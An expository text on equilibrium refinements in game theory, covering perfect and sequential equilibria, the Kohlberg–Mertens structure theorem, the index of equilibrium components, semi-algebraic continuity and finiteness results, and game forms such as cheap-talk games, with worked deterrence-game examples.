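Selten's perfect equilibria, introduced in 1975, are limits of equilibria in games where players must give every action at least a small positive probability. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential. Kreps and Wilson showed that for almost all terminal payoffs, every sequential equilibrium outcome is also a perfect equilibrium outcome, and almost all sequential equilibrium strategy profiles are perfect. Blume and Zame later showed that for almost all terminal payoffs, every sequential equilibrium strategy profile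 is perfect.

Perfect and sequential equilibrium differ in whether payoffs may change along with strategies. In a perfect equilibrium, the actions that players use must be optimal against some sequence of nearby strategies in which every action has positive probability. Kreps and Wilson showed, in a result that Blume and Zame restate, that the requirement for a sequential equilibrium is the same, except that payoffs may also vary along the sequence as long as they converge to the true ones.

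In the game where two players each get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, the equilibrium (B, B) is sequential but not perfect. It is not perfect because if the opponent has any chance of choosing A, then A gives a positive expected payoff and B gives 0. To see why it is sequential, consider a nearby game in which (B, B) gives each player δ instead of 0, and each player chooses A with probability δ². Then B gives δ(1 − δ²) and A gives δ². For δ = 0.1 these are 0.099 and 0.01, and B stays better as δ shrinks to 0. (B, B) is also perfect for every positive δ, but not at δ = 0. Kreps and Wilson showed that sequential and perfect equilibria can differ only at payoffs of this kind, where a limit of perfect equilibria of nearby games is not perfect.

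Credible threats also tend to make deviating strictly worse than staying on the path. Govindan and Wilson consider off-path behavior that is optimal given beliefs that put weight only on the deviations that lower the deviating player's payoff least. They show that at generic payoffs, such behavior never leaves a player indifferent about deviating. If k deviations tie with staying on the path, the beliefs about which of them occurred add k − 1 unknowns, since the weights sum to 1. But the ties add k equations, so solutions exist only for a lower-dimensional set of payoffs.

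The entry game has one deviation, In, so a tie between In and Out adds an equation and no unknowns. If, after In, both players would go right, entering gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and if they would randomize, it gives 3/4. Player 1 is indifferent between In and Out only if Out gives exactly one of these amounts. In the actual game Out gives 2, which is more than either amount, so both threats deter entry.

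## 1986: Kohlberg and Mertens describe the graph of equilibria over all payoff tables

Harsanyi's proof sets aside a small set of exceptional tables. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved a theorem that covers every table of a given size, exceptional or not. It concerns the equilibrium graph, the set of all pairs of a payoff table and an equilibrium of that table. Their structure theorem has two parts:

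- The graph is homeomorphic to the space of tables. That is, one can match pairs with tables one to one, so that the matching is continuous in both directions.
- One can continuously deform the projection, which sends each pair to its table and drops the equilibrium, into a matching of this kind.

Both parts can be seen in a one-player choice between an ending with payoff a and an ending with payoff b. Let d = a − b, and let x be the probability of the first ending. Plotted over d, the equilibria form a staircase with a single step at d = 0, where x rises from 0 to 1. If each point is labeled d + x, the labels are negative on the lower level, run from 0 to 1 up the step, and exceed 1 on the upper level. Every real number therefore labels exactly one point, so the staircase is a bent line. The projection sends each point to d, and letting s fall from 1 to 0 in d + sx deforms this labeling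 into the projection.

### The construction

With several players, a strategy's payoff depends on what the others do, so adding probabilities to payoffs takes more care. Kohlberg and Mertens change only one part of the table. *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-form games* (Pahl, 2022) describes the construction for any number of players, and *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) for two.

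For each strategy of each player, take the average of that player's payoffs over all combinations of the other players' plans, with equal weights. Subtract this average from each of the payoffs, and call what is left the remainder. The remainder never changes. Given an equilibrium, replace each strategy's average with

z = (probability of the strategy) + (its expected payoff against the others),

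then add the remainder back. This gives a new table of the same size, which is the one that the construction matches with the original table and equilibrium.

Take the deterrence game and the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 would fight with probability 1/2. Player 1's averages are 1 for Out and 1 for In. Player 2's are 1.5 for Fight and 2 for Accommodate. The remainder is

| | Fight | Accommodate |
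|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1 |
| **In** | −1, −1.5 | 1, −1 |

Against this strategy of player 2, both Out and In are worth 1 to player 1, so player 1's z is (1 + 1, 0 + 1) = (2, 1). Against Out, both of player 2's strategies are worth 3, so player 2's z is (3.5, 3.5). Adding these numbers to the remainder gives the new table:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 5 | 2, 4.5 |
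| **In** | 0, 2 | 2, 2.5 |

To go back, suppose we have only this last table. Its averages, which are the values of z, are (2, 1) for player 1 and (3.5, 3.5) for player 2. We replace each z with the nearest probability vector by subtracting the same number from every entry and setting any negative results to zero. We choose the number so that the resulting entries add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from (2, 1) gives (1, 0), so player 1 stays out. Subtracting 3 from (3.5, 3.5) gives (1/2, 1/2), so player 2 would fight half the time.

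This works because all the strategies a player uses in equilibrium have the same expected payoff, and no other strategy has a higher one. Adsul and colleagues picture the entries of z as poles standing in water. If the water level equals the player's equilibrium payoff, each pole sticks out by the probability of its strategy, which is zero for unused strategies. Only one water level leaves a total length of 1 above the surface, so z determines both the payoff and the probabilities. In the example, the levels are 1 and 3, which are the players' payoffs from Out.

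The last step is to recover the original averages. Subtracting the probabilities from z leaves the expected payoffs, (1, 1) for player 1 and (3, 3) for player 2. At this equilibrium, the remainder contributes (0, 0) to player 1's expected payoffs and (1.5, 1) to player 2's. Subtracting these contributions gives (1, 1) and (1.5, 2), the averages of the deterrence game.

The procedure can start from any table, because every list of numbers has a nearest probability vector, and it always produces a table together with one of its equilibria. Each step is continuous in both directions. The construction also works when there are ties, so it covers tables with a continuum of equilibria. For instance, the whole segment of equilibria with Out becomes a segment of values of z, from (2, 1) and (3.5, 3.5) at f = 1/2 to (2, 0) and (4, 3) at f = 1.

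### How the graph folds over the tables

The graph of equilibria is homeomorphic to the space of payoff tables, but it folds over that space. A table with three equilibria has three points of the graph above it, one for each equilibrium.

The two-by-two game after In in the entry game has three equilibria, and two numbers are enough to show the folds in its equilibrium graph. Let A₁ be player 1's average payoff from left minus the average from right, and let A₂ be the same difference for player 2. In the original table, A₁ = 1 and A₂ = −1. Let D₁ and D₂ be the corresponding differences in z. The remainder stays fixed, so only the averages vary. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, uses a graph of this kind, where payoffs change only through bonuses for individual strategies, and notes that it is homeomorphic to the space of bonuses.

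Write c(D) for the number D cut off at −1 and 1, so that c(4) = 1 and c(1/2) = 1/2. If x and y are the probabilities of left, the nearest-point step gives 2x − 1 = c(D₁) and 2y − 1 = c(D₂), and the projection becomes

A₁ = D₁ − c(D₁) − 2c(D₂),

A₂ = D₂ − c(D₂) − 2c(D₁).

If D₁ and D₂ are both above 1, both players go left, and the formulas subtract 3 from each coordinate. If both are below −1, both players go right, and the formulas add 3. But if both are between −1 and 1, then A₁ = −2D₂ and A₂ = −2D₁, so the projection reflects this middle square and doubles its sides. In the strips next to the square, only one player randomizes. The projection flattens each strip onto a line, and the tables on that line have a continuum of equilibria.

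For the original table, the three points that project to A₁ = 1, A₂ = −1 are

| D₁ | D₂ | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | both left |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | x = 3/4, y = 1/4 |
| −2 | −4 | both right |

There are three layers when A₁ and A₂ both lie strictly between −2 and 2. If either lies outside that range and neither equals 2 or −2, there is only one layer.

Each layer counts as +1 if the projection preserves its orientation and as −1 if the projection reverses that orientation. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 where there are three layers, and it is also 1 where there is one. This sum is the degree of the projection.

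The second part of the structure theorem is that the degree is 1 for tables of every size. To see why, we can multiply the terms that the formulas subtract from D₁ and D₂ by a number s, and let s fall from 1 to 0. At s = 0 nothing is subtracted, so there is a single layer, right side up. As s changes, layers can appear or disappear only in pairs with opposite signs, so their signed count stays the same. This argument would fail only if a layer could arrive from infinitely far away, which is impossible because the subtracted terms are bounded. They never exceed 3 in this example. For larger tables they consist of a probability and an expected value of the remainder, which are both bounded when the remainder is fixed.

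One consequence is Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, since a table without one would have a count of zero. Another is the 1971 result that almost every table has an odd number of equilibria, since an even number of +1s and −1s cannot add up to 1.

### The index of a component

The sign of a layer at a regular equilibrium is the index of that equilibrium. One can also find it without the construction, from the Jacobian of the indifference equations. If each equation has the form

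(payoff of the reference strategy) − (payoff of k) = 0,

the index is the sign of the Jacobian's determinant. A pure equilibrium in which every deviation is strictly worse has no such equations, and its index is +1. In the construction this is because a small change in z leaves the nearest probability vector where it was, so the projection only shifts nearby points without turning them over.

A component with many equilibria also has an index. To find it, we surround the component with a region that contains no other equilibria of the game, even on its boundary. We then change the table slightly, so that all its equilibria are regular, and add up the signs of those inside the region. The sum does not depend on which small change we make, because equilibria near the component cannot cross the region's boundary and can appear or disappear only in pairs with opposite signs.

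For the segment of equilibria with Out, raise player 2's payoff in the cell (Out, Fight) from 3 to 3 + δ, as before. For small positive δ, the two equilibria near the segment are (Out, Fight), which is now strict and has index +1, and the mixed equilibrium with entry probability p = δ/(1 + δ) and fight probability f = 1/2. Taking Out and Accommodate as the reference strategies, the left-hand sides of the mixed equilibrium's equations are

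2f − 1 and p − δ(1 − p).

The matrix of derivatives with respect to p and f has rows (0, 2) and (1 + δ, 0). Its determinant is −2(1 + δ), so the index is −1, and the segment therefore has index 0. Negative δ gives the same result, because there are then no equilibria near the segment. The other component, (In, Accommodate), is a strict equilibrium with index +1. Demichelis and colleagues note that in any tree where every player sees all earlier moves, at generic payoffs, the component with the subgame-perfect outcome has index +1 and every other component has index 0.

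The indices of all components add up to the degree of the projection, which is 1, so every table has at least one component with a nonzero index. After any small change to the table, there is still an equilibrium near such a component, because the signed count of equilibria near it stays nonzero. No single equilibrium in the component has to survive, since different payoff changes may leave equilibria near different parts of it. This is the main reason later work on robustness deals with components.

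An older definition of the index does not use the graph. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of certain continuous maps from strategy profiles to strategy profiles, and topologists had already defined an index for fixed points. DeMichelis and Germano showed in 2000 that the two definitions agree for every such map that also varies continuously with the payoffs.

The segment in the deterrence game has index 0 and does not survive, but Pahl cites Hauk and Hurkens (2002) to show that some components with index 0 survive all small changes to their payoff table. A component has index 0 exactly when one can add strategies that duplicate existing ones and then eliminate all equilibria near it with arbitrarily small payoff changes. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023) extends this result to components with a nonzero index.

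An isolated equilibrium can have index 0 too. Pahl's example is a game by E. Solan and O. N. Solan in which three players each choose A or B. B always gives 0. A gives 1 if the other two players choose alike. If they differ, player 1's A gives 3 when player 2 is the one who chose A, and −5 when it was player 3. Likewise, player 2's A gives 3 when player 3 chose A and −5 when player 1 did, and player 3's A gives 3 when player 1 chose A and −5 when player 2 did. If everyone chooses each action with probability 1/2, A's expected payoff is (1 + 1 + 3 − 5)/4 = 0, the same as B's, so this is an equilibrium. Its determinant is zero, so the sign rule does not apply.

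Let player 1's probability of A be 1/2 + t, and give player 1 a bonus β for choosing A. The indifference conditions of players 2 and 3 determine the other two probabilities as functions of t, and player 1's condition then becomes

12t²/(1 − t²) + β = 0.

At β = 0 the only solution is t = 0. If β is positive there is no solution, so the equilibrium disappears. If β is negative there are two (t ≈ ±0.1 at β = −0.12). The equilibrium at β = 0 therefore has index 0. The strict equilibrium in which everyone chooses A has index +1.

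In this example it was easy to find a payoff change that removes the equilibrium, but in general it is not clear which changes to try or how small they must be. Pahl gives an algebraic formula for the index of an isolated equilibrium that uses only the indifference equations. It applies when every player uses every strategy and the equations satisfy a finiteness condition. If the matrix of derivatives is also only one short of full rank, as it is here, the index can only be −1, 0 or +1, and it is 0 exactly when the equilibrium does not survive. Pahl proves that without the rank condition, every integer is the index of some isolated equilibrium in a three-player game.

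### Why the construction fails in a game tree

The matching treats z as a bonus that a player gets for choosing a strategy, whatever the others do. A payoff table can always include such a bonus, but in a tree, player 2 would have to get a bonus for Fight even when player 1 stays out and the game ends before player 2 moves.

The worked example above has this problem. In the matching table, player 2's payoffs in the two cells of the Out row are 5 and 4.5, although both cells stand for the same ending. No choice of terminal payoffs produces that table, so the construction matches a game that comes from the tree with one that does not.

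The argument can still work when the tables are restricted. Adsul and colleagues consider two-player tables in which the sum of the players' payoffs in each cell must stay the same, as in a zero-sum game. The original matching also violates this restriction, but they found one that satisfies it. When the new matching adds a bonus to player 2's payoffs in a column, it subtracts the same amount from player 1's payoffs in that column. This does not affect player 1's choice, because every row loses the same amount. So at least one component survives all small changes that keep the sums fixed.

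The natural analogue in a tree is to add the bonus for an action only at the endings that follow it. In the deterrence game, this adds f to player 2's payoff from fighting an entry and 1 − f to the payoff from accommodating it. Original payoffs of 0 and 1 with f = 1/2 give sums of 0.5 and 1.5, but so do payoffs of −0.5 and 1.5 with f = 1. Player 1 is willing to stay out in both cases, so two different equilibria have the same sums. The water level determines f only if player 1 enters with positive probability, because when player 1 stays out, every f is a best reply for player 2.

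No other choice of bonuses can help, because the first part of the theorem is false for this tree. The space of terminal payoffs has six dimensions. Every game with payoffs near the original ones has a segment of equilibria with Out, so the graph contains a seven-dimensional piece. Homeomorphisms preserve dimension, so the graph cannot be homeomorphic to the space of payoffs.

Replacing equilibria with equilibrium outcomes removes the extra dimension, but the graph still has the wrong shape. Let w be player 1's payoff from Out, and keep the other five payoffs as they are. "In, then Accommodate" is an outcome for w ≤ 2, and Out is an outcome for w ≥ 0. At w = 2 player 1 is indifferent, and entering with any probability gives an equilibrium outcome, which connects the two. Drawn over w, the outcomes therefore form a line with a side branch, which is not homeomorphic to a line. The side branch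 is the outcome Out for w between 0 and 2. It ends at w = 0 because below that even a certain fight does not deter entry. In the space of tables the branch does not end this way, because the equilibria in which player 2 is certain to fight and those in which player 2 randomizes are separate layers that meet along a fold.

Some of the theorem's consequences do not need a homeomorphism. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk (2020), in *Myopic equilibria, the spanning property and subgame bundles*, use a weaker condition, roughly that the graph contains a sheet covering the space of games an odd number of times. They show that if the payoffs of a family of games satisfy this condition, so do the equilibria. This result can be used to prove, entirely in behavior strategies, that a game tree has an equilibrium. To recover a full structure theorem for the terminal payoffs of a tree, Govindan and Wilson (2002)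 had to restrict slightly which strategies the players may use.

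## 1994 to 2001: algebraic proofs and why every equilibrium outcome survives at generic payoffs

Polynomial inequalities describe the graph of equilibria over a tree's terminal payoffs. This is enough to show that, at generic terminal payoffs, every equilibrium outcome survives small payoff changes, including outcomes that rest on threats nobody would carry out. The graph lacks the simple shape that Kohlberg and Mertens found for normal-form games, but the proof does not need it.

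The result follows from a continuity theorem in Blume and Zame's 1994 *Econometrica* paper, whose main aim was to compare sequential and perfect equilibria. Schanuel, Simon and Zame had already derived the continuity of many kinds of equilibrium in 1991, in work on a different topic.

### Equilibria as solutions of inequalities

The equilibria of a single game are the solutions to finitely many polynomial inequalities in the choice probabilities. Expected payoffs are also polynomial in the terminal payoffs, so the same inequalities describe the whole equilibrium graph when the terminal payoffs are treated as variables.

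In the deterrence game, let w be player 1's payoff from Out and keep the other five payoffs as they are. With p again the probability of In and f the probability of Fight, the equilibria are the solutions of

p(2(1 − f) − w) ≥ 0,

(1 − p)(w − 2(1 − f)) ≥ 0,

pf ≤ 0,

where p and f lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 cannot gain by switching to Out if the first inequality holds, or to In if the second holds. The third rules out a gain for player 2 from switching to Accommodate. Switching to Fight never helps player 2, so it needs no inequality.

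Semi-algebraic sets cannot be very complicated. Each has finitely many connected components, so the set of whole numbers is not semi-algebraic. Blume and Zame show that a semi-algebraic function is continuous outside a closed semi-algebraic set of lower dimension than its domain. It therefore cannot be discontinuous everywhere, as is the function that equals 1 at every rational number and 0 at every other number.

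Many statements about equilibria also contain "there is" or "for every". For instance, Out is an equilibrium outcome of the deterrence game if there is an f between 0 and 1 with 2(1 − f) ≤ w. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem lets one rewrite any such statement using only polynomial equations and inequalities in the remaining variables. Here the rewritten statement is w ≥ 0. The theorem requires "there is" and "for every" to refer to real numbers, not to sets or sequences of them.

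Blume and Zame can write down the inequalities for Nash equilibria directly, but they need the theorem for perfect equilibria, whose definition involves a sequence of games. They replace the sequence with a statement about numbers. A profile is perfect if, for every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there are minimum probabilities smaller than ε for which the constrained game has an equilibrium within δ of the profile. Similar rewriting works for most other kinds of equilibrium. They are unsure only about stable equilibrium, which selects sets of profiles instead of single profiles.

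According to Blume and Zame, the first use of the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem in game theory seems to have been in Kohlberg's master's thesis at the Hebrew University.

### Dividing the payoff space into pieces

The main tool is generic local triviality, a theorem that Hardt published in 1980. It applies to any continuous semi-algebraic map, and here the map takes each point of the equilibrium graph to its payoffs. The theorem guarantees that removing some closed, lower-dimensional semi-algebraic set from the payoff space leaves finitely many open, connected pieces, and that the graph is a product over each piece. That is, each piece has a fixed set, called the fiber, and a matching, continuous in both directions, between pairs (payoffs, point of the fiber) and the equilibria of the games in that piece. Each pair is matched with an equilibrium of the game that has the pair's payoffs.

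For the deterrence game with only w varying, it is enough to remove the two points w = 0 and w = 2:

| Payoff w from Out | Equilibria | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | p = 1, f = 0 | In, then Accommodate |
| 0 | p = 1, f = 0; and p = 0, f = 1 | In, then Accommodate; Out |
| between 0 and 2 | p = 1, f = 0; and p = 0 with any f from 1 − w/2 to 1 | In, then Accommodate; Out |
| 2 | p = 0 with any f; and f = 0 with any p | every mixture of Out and "In, then Accommodate" |
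| above 2 | p = 0 with any f | Out |

Between 0 and 2, the fiber is a point together with an interval. The segment of equilibria with Out gets longer as w rises, but we can label its points with a number t from 0 to 1 by setting

f = 1 − wt/2.

The same labels work for every w in this range. They stop working at w = 0, where the segment shrinks to a single point and every t gives f = 1. At w = 2 the segment meets the other equilibrium, and a second segment joins them.

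Blume and Zame use this theorem in place of the implicit function theorem and Sard's theorem, which earlier proofs used. Generic local triviality does not need a Jacobian, so it also covers games whose equilibria form a continuum. That makes it useful for trees, where the equilibria with Out are never locally unique at generic payoffs.

### Why every outcome survives

The rule that assigns each choice of payoffs its set of equilibria is continuous if it meets two conditions. First, when a sequence of games converges to a limit game, any limit of their equilibria must be an equilibrium of the limit game. This holds at all payoffs because equilibrium is defined by weak inequalities, which still hold in the limit. Second, each equilibrium of a game must be close to some equilibrium of every nearby game. This condition can fail. For example, (In, Accommodate) is an equilibrium at w = 2, but at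 w = 2.001 player 1 stays out in every equilibrium.

The product structure guarantees the second condition within each piece. Let u be payoffs in one of the pieces and s any equilibrium of that game. The matching assigns s to some point c of the fiber. Because the piece is open, it also contains every u′ close enough to u, and the matching pairs u′ and the same c with an equilibrium of the new game. Because the matching is continuous, this equilibrium approaches s as u′ approaches u.

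For example, suppose w = 1 and player 2 would fight with probability f = 0.7. This equilibrium has the label t = 0.6. If w rises to 1.1, the equilibrium with the same label has f = 0.67.

Nearby equilibria have nearby outcomes, so every equilibrium outcome of a game in one of the pieces survives.

Blume and Zame state that, for any tree, the sets of Nash, subgame-perfect, sequential and perfect equilibria all vary continuously with the terminal payoffs outside a closed, lower-dimensional semi-algebraic set of payoffs. Every Nash equilibrium at payoffs outside that set is therefore essential, in the sense Wu and Jiang used for tables, as long as only the terminal payoffs can change. These equilibria may not be essential when every entry of the table can change. For example, the equilibria with Out in the deterrence game are not.

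So at generic payoffs, requiring an outcome to survive small changes to the terminal payoffs does not eliminate any equilibrium outcome. Someone who finds Out implausible in the deterrence game needs another argument, such as Selten's objection to the threat, or must allow more kinds of changes. The continuity result for subgame-perfect equilibria does ensure that small payoff changes do not make an incredible threat credible. If Out were a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome at payoffs arbitrarily close to the original ones, it would also be one at the original payoffs.

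### What happens to the threats

We can also prove, without using generic local triviality, that an outcome survives. The proof uses two facts about generic payoffs. Behavior on the path is a regular equilibrium of the pruned tree, and each component contains equilibria at which every deviation off the path is strictly worse than staying on it. Pahl and Pimienta also use the second fact. We choose one of these equilibria and keep its behavior off the path fixed. When the payoffs change a little, the implicit function theorem gives a slightly adjusted equilibrium on the path, and the deviations are still strictly worse.

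Suppose player 1 chooses Left, Right or Challenge. Player 2 observes whether player 1 chose Challenge but cannot tell Left from Right. If there is no challenge, player 2 chooses left or right, and the payoffs are, as in the entry game, (3, 1) if both go left, (1, 3) if both go right, and (0, 0) otherwise. After a challenge, player 2 chooses Fight, which gives (0, 0), or Accommodate, which gives (2, 1).

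In one equilibrium, player 1 goes left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4, and player 2 goes left with probability 1/4. Player 1's expected payoff is 3/4. To deter a challenge, player 2 must fight with a probability f that satisfies 2(1 − f) ≤ 3/4, so f must be at least 5/8. Let f be 0.7, so that challenging gives player 1 only 0.6.

If player 1's payoff when both go left rises from 3 to 3.1, player 2's probability of going left falls to about 0.244, as in the two-by-two table, and player 1's expected payoff rises to about 0.756. The threat to fight with probability 0.7 still works, because a challenge still gives 0.6. The probability that both go left falls from 0.1875 to about 0.183. A surviving outcome can change slightly in this way unless it leads to a single ending with certainty, as Out does in the deterrence game.

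Some outcomes also survive at exceptional payoffs. In the deterrence game with w = 0, "In, then Accommodate" survives, while Out disappears for any negative w. With w = 2, only Out survives. "In, then Accommodate" disappears when w rises slightly, and no mixture of the two outcomes has an equilibrium outcome near it when w is slightly above or below 2.

### The 2001 proof that the number of outcomes is finite

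The survival argument would work even if a game had infinitely many equilibrium outcomes. Kreps and Wilson had used Sard's theorem to prove that there are finitely many outcomes at generic payoffs. In *Direct Proofs*, Govindan and Wilson proved this with elementary semi-algebraic geometry instead, for both payoff tables and trees with perfect recall. Pahl and Pimienta follow the same method in an appendix.

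The proof compares the dimension of the payoff space, N × Z, with the dimension of the outcome graph, the set of all pairs of a payoff assignment and an equilibrium outcome of the resulting game. A pair belongs to this set exactly when some equilibrium produces the outcome, so the set is semi-algebraic by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem.

If the outcome graph has dimension at most N × Z, the number of outcomes is finite at generic payoffs. The payoff space divides into pieces over which the outcome graph is a product. Over a piece of dimension N × Z, the graph's dimension is N × Z plus the dimension of the fiber. Since the graph's dimension is at most N × Z, the fiber must have dimension zero. A semi-algebraic set of dimension zero is finite, because it has finitely many connected components and each is a single point.

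We still have to bound the dimension of the outcome graph. We divide the outcomes into the same cases as in the 1982 proof, each with m unknown probabilities and m indifference equations.

We also need the equations to be independent, so that each removes one dimension. We can show this using the bonuses from the 1982 argument, which raise a player's payoff at every ending after a particular action. We list each player's equations in order, starting with those for the player's last information sets. A bonus for an action then changes that action's equation one for one, and otherwise affects only equations further down the list.

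The matrix of derivatives with respect to the bonuses is therefore triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. The m equations are then independent whatever the probabilities are, and the solution set has dimension N × Z, with N × Z − m free dimensions of payoffs and m free probabilities. The requirement that no one gains by deviating to an unused action can only remove solutions. There are finitely many cases, so the whole outcome graph has dimension at most N × Z.

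We can check this count for the deterrence tree. Let player 1 get w from Out, b from Fight and a from Accommodate. Let player 2 get c from Fight and d from Accommodate. The sixth payoff, player 2's payoff from Out, does not appear in any equation.

| Actions in use | Unknown probabilities | Equations | Free payoffs + free probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | none | none | 6 + 0 |
| In, with Fight or with Accommodate | none | none | 6 + 0 |
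| In, with both replies | f | c = d | 5 + 1 |
| Out and In, with Fight | p | w = b | 5 + 1 |
| Out and In, with Accommodate | p | w = a | 5 + 1 |
| Out and In, with both replies | p, f | c = d, w = bf + a(1 − f) | 4 + 2 |

The total is always six. Whenever a probability is free, the payoffs must satisfy at least one equation, so a continuum of outcomes is possible only if c = d, w = b or w = a.

The count would fail if we used equilibria instead of outcomes, because the equilibria with Out form a seven-dimensional set. So we have to ignore behavior off the path in the proof.

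Removing the three surfaces leaves eight pieces, since each of the three comparisons can go either way. Two pieces have two outcomes each. In one, which contains the original game, player 2 prefers Accommodate and b < w < a. In the other, Fight and Accommodate exchange roles. The other six pieces have one outcome each.

Every tree has a similar bound on the number of outcomes at generic payoffs, because there are finitely many pieces and the number is the same throughout each piece. For the deterrence tree, the bound is two. Kreps and Wilson's statement that the number is finite for almost all payoffs would, by itself, allow it to grow without limit as the payoffs vary.

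### Why sequential equilibria are usually perfect

Blume and Zame's main theorem is that the sequential and perfect equilibria are the same strategy profiles for all payoffs outside a closed, lower-dimensional set. For payoffs in that set the two can differ, because a sequential equilibrium, unlike a perfect one, may be a limit of equilibria of games whose payoffs also vary.

Luo, Qian and Sun illustrate the difference in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium: an extension* (2020). In a version of their example, player 1 chooses S, which ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 2, or else L or R. After L or R, player 2 chooses l or r without knowing which of the two player 1 chose:

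| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **R** | 1, 1 | 0, u |

The profile (S, r) is a Nash equilibrium for every u, because r makes both L and R worse for player 1 than S. But player 2 moves only if player 1 chooses L or R by mistake. If these mistakes have probabilities λ and ρ, choosing r instead of l gains player 2

ρ(u − 1) − λ.

If u is greater than 1, this gain is positive when λ is small enough compared with ρ, so (S, r) is perfect. If u is less than 1, the gain is always negative, so (S, r) is neither perfect nor sequential. At u = 1 the gain is −λ, which is negative however small λ is, so (S, r) is not perfect. But if u = 1 + 2ε along the sequence, with ρ = ε and λ = ε², the gain is 2ε² − ε² = ε², which is positive. Since u converges to 1 as ε falls to 0, (S, r) is sequential at u = 1.

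The two kinds of equilibrium differ here only at the edge of the range of u for which r can be optimal. Blume and Zame prove that, in general, the two kinds cannot differ throughout an open set of payoffs. Suppose every game in some open set had a sequential equilibrium that was not perfect. On a smaller open set, we could then choose one such equilibrium σ(u) for each u so that σ(u) varied continuously with u. We could also choose them so that, for some fixed distance, the same for every u, no equilibrium with payoffs u and small minimum probabilities came within that distance of σ(u).

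Let u be in this set. Since σ(u) is sequential, there are payoffs uₙ converging to u and minimum probabilities converging to zero, with corresponding equilibria sₙ converging to σ(u). Because σ is continuous, σ(uₙ) also converges to σ(u). For large n, sₙ is therefore closer to σ(uₙ) than the fixed distance allows, which is a contradiction.

The argument requires a continuous choice of σ, which is possible because the sets involved are semi-algebraic. If they were not, the payoffs at which the two kinds of equilibrium differ could be scattered so that no continuous choice existed.

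Blume and Zame also give a two-part condition that applies to individual games. Perfect and sequential equilibria coincide at given payoffs if limits of perfect equilibria of nearby games are perfect, and if every sequential equilibrium is close to some sequential equilibrium of each nearby game. Kreps and Wilson had asserted without proof that the first part is enough.

Luo and colleagues extended the theorem to concepts that require less agreement among the players' beliefs, such as self-confirming equilibrium, in which players may be wrong about behavior they never observe. Their result confirmed a 1999 conjecture by Dekel and colleagues that the sequential and perfect versions of one such concept coincide at generic payoffs.

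Some differences between equilibrium concepts remain at generic payoffs. Myerson's proper equilibrium, introduced in 1978, requires a player's worse mistakes to be much less likely than less harmful ones. In the example above, when player 2 chooses r, player 1 loses 1 by choosing L instead of S, and 2 by choosing R. R must therefore be much less likely than L, which makes l the better choice for player 2. So for every u greater than 1, (S, r) is perfect but not proper, and no small change in the payoffs makes the two concepts agree.

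### How much "generic" guarantees

None of these theorems gives the size of a safe payoff change. The deterrence game is generic at both w = 1 and w = 0.02, so a safe range exists in both cases. At w = 1, Out survives if every payoff changes by less than 1/2. At w = 0.02, Out can disappear if player 1's payoffs from Out and from a fight each change by slightly more than 0.01, in opposite directions. The safe range at w = 0.02 may be smaller than the error in the modeler's estimates.

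Such near-ties are not especially rare. Suppose we draw the six payoffs of the deterrence tree independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and measure each to within 0.01. Two payoffs that differ by less than 0.02 may then be too close to rank. An exact tie has probability zero, but there is about an 11 percent chance that at least one of the three comparisons that separate the pieces is this close. Larger trees usually involve more comparisons, and so more chances for a near-tie.

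Exact ties can also be built into a game. If player 2 in the deterrence game is a manager on a fixed salary, then c = d, and the continuum of outcomes that comes with this tie remains when the salary or player 1's payoffs change slightly. Repeated games have ties because different sequences of play can add up to the same total payoffs, and Pahl and Pimienta give an example in which such ties produce a continuum of equilibrium outcomes. The finiteness theorem does not apply to families of games like these, since the whole family can lie inside the exceptional set.

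## 1997 to 2020: when several endings must carry the same payoff

Exact ties are unavoidable when different endings of a game lead to the same result. For example, voters may care who wins an election but not who voted for whom. A game form, which describes such situations, consists of the players' strategies, a finite list of results, and a rule that assigns a result, or a lottery over results, to every combination of strategies. Each player has a utility for each result, and only these utilities can change. Much of the literature calls the results "outcomes", but here an outcome is still a probability distribution over the endings of a tree.

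With N players and R results, N × R utilities determine all the terminal payoffs. If the tree has Z endings and Z is greater than R, the payoffs these utilities can produce form a subspace with fewer than N × Z dimensions. This subspace has measure zero in the space of all terminal payoffs, so Kreps and Wilson's finiteness theorem does not settle what happens in a game form, even for generic utilities.

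Sometimes the subspace lies inside the exceptional set for a harmless reason. If a single player chooses between two endings that lead to the same result, there is always a continuum of equilibrium outcomes, but they all give that result. For game forms, it makes more sense to ask whether the equilibria produce finitely many distributions over results. Govindan and McLennan (2001), in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, studied the conjecture that they do for generic utilities and found a counterexample with three players.

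The 1982 proof fails for game forms because it gives a player a bonus at every ending that follows one particular action. In a game form, the endings after a different action may have the same results, and then both actions get the bonus. Positive theorems for game forms therefore require other arguments, and most of these theorems cover a particular kind of game.

### Cheap talk, voting and networks

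In a sender–receiver cheap-talk game, the sender has private information, called a type, and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action. Utilities depend on the type and the action but not on the message. With two types, two messages and two actions, the tree has eight endings but only four results, one for each combination of type and action.

Sender-receiver cheap-talk games always have equilibria in which the receiver ignores the message. The sender can then randomize between messages in any way that reveals nothing about the type, which gives a continuum of outcomes that all have the same distribution over results. Park (1997) proved in *Generic finiteness of equilibrium outcome distributions for sender-receiver cheap-talk games* that, for generic utilities, the set of all equilibria produces only finitely many distributions over results. The theorem assumes finitely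 many types and actions, and a positive probability for every type.

The proof, which Park first circulated in 1993, starts by removing unused messages and merging those that get the same response, which does not change the distribution over results. For each remaining message, Park records which types send it and which actions may follow it. At generic utilities, at most one of these simplified equilibria fits each record, and none uses more messages than there are types. So there are finitely many simplified equilibria, even if the sender has infinitely many messages available.

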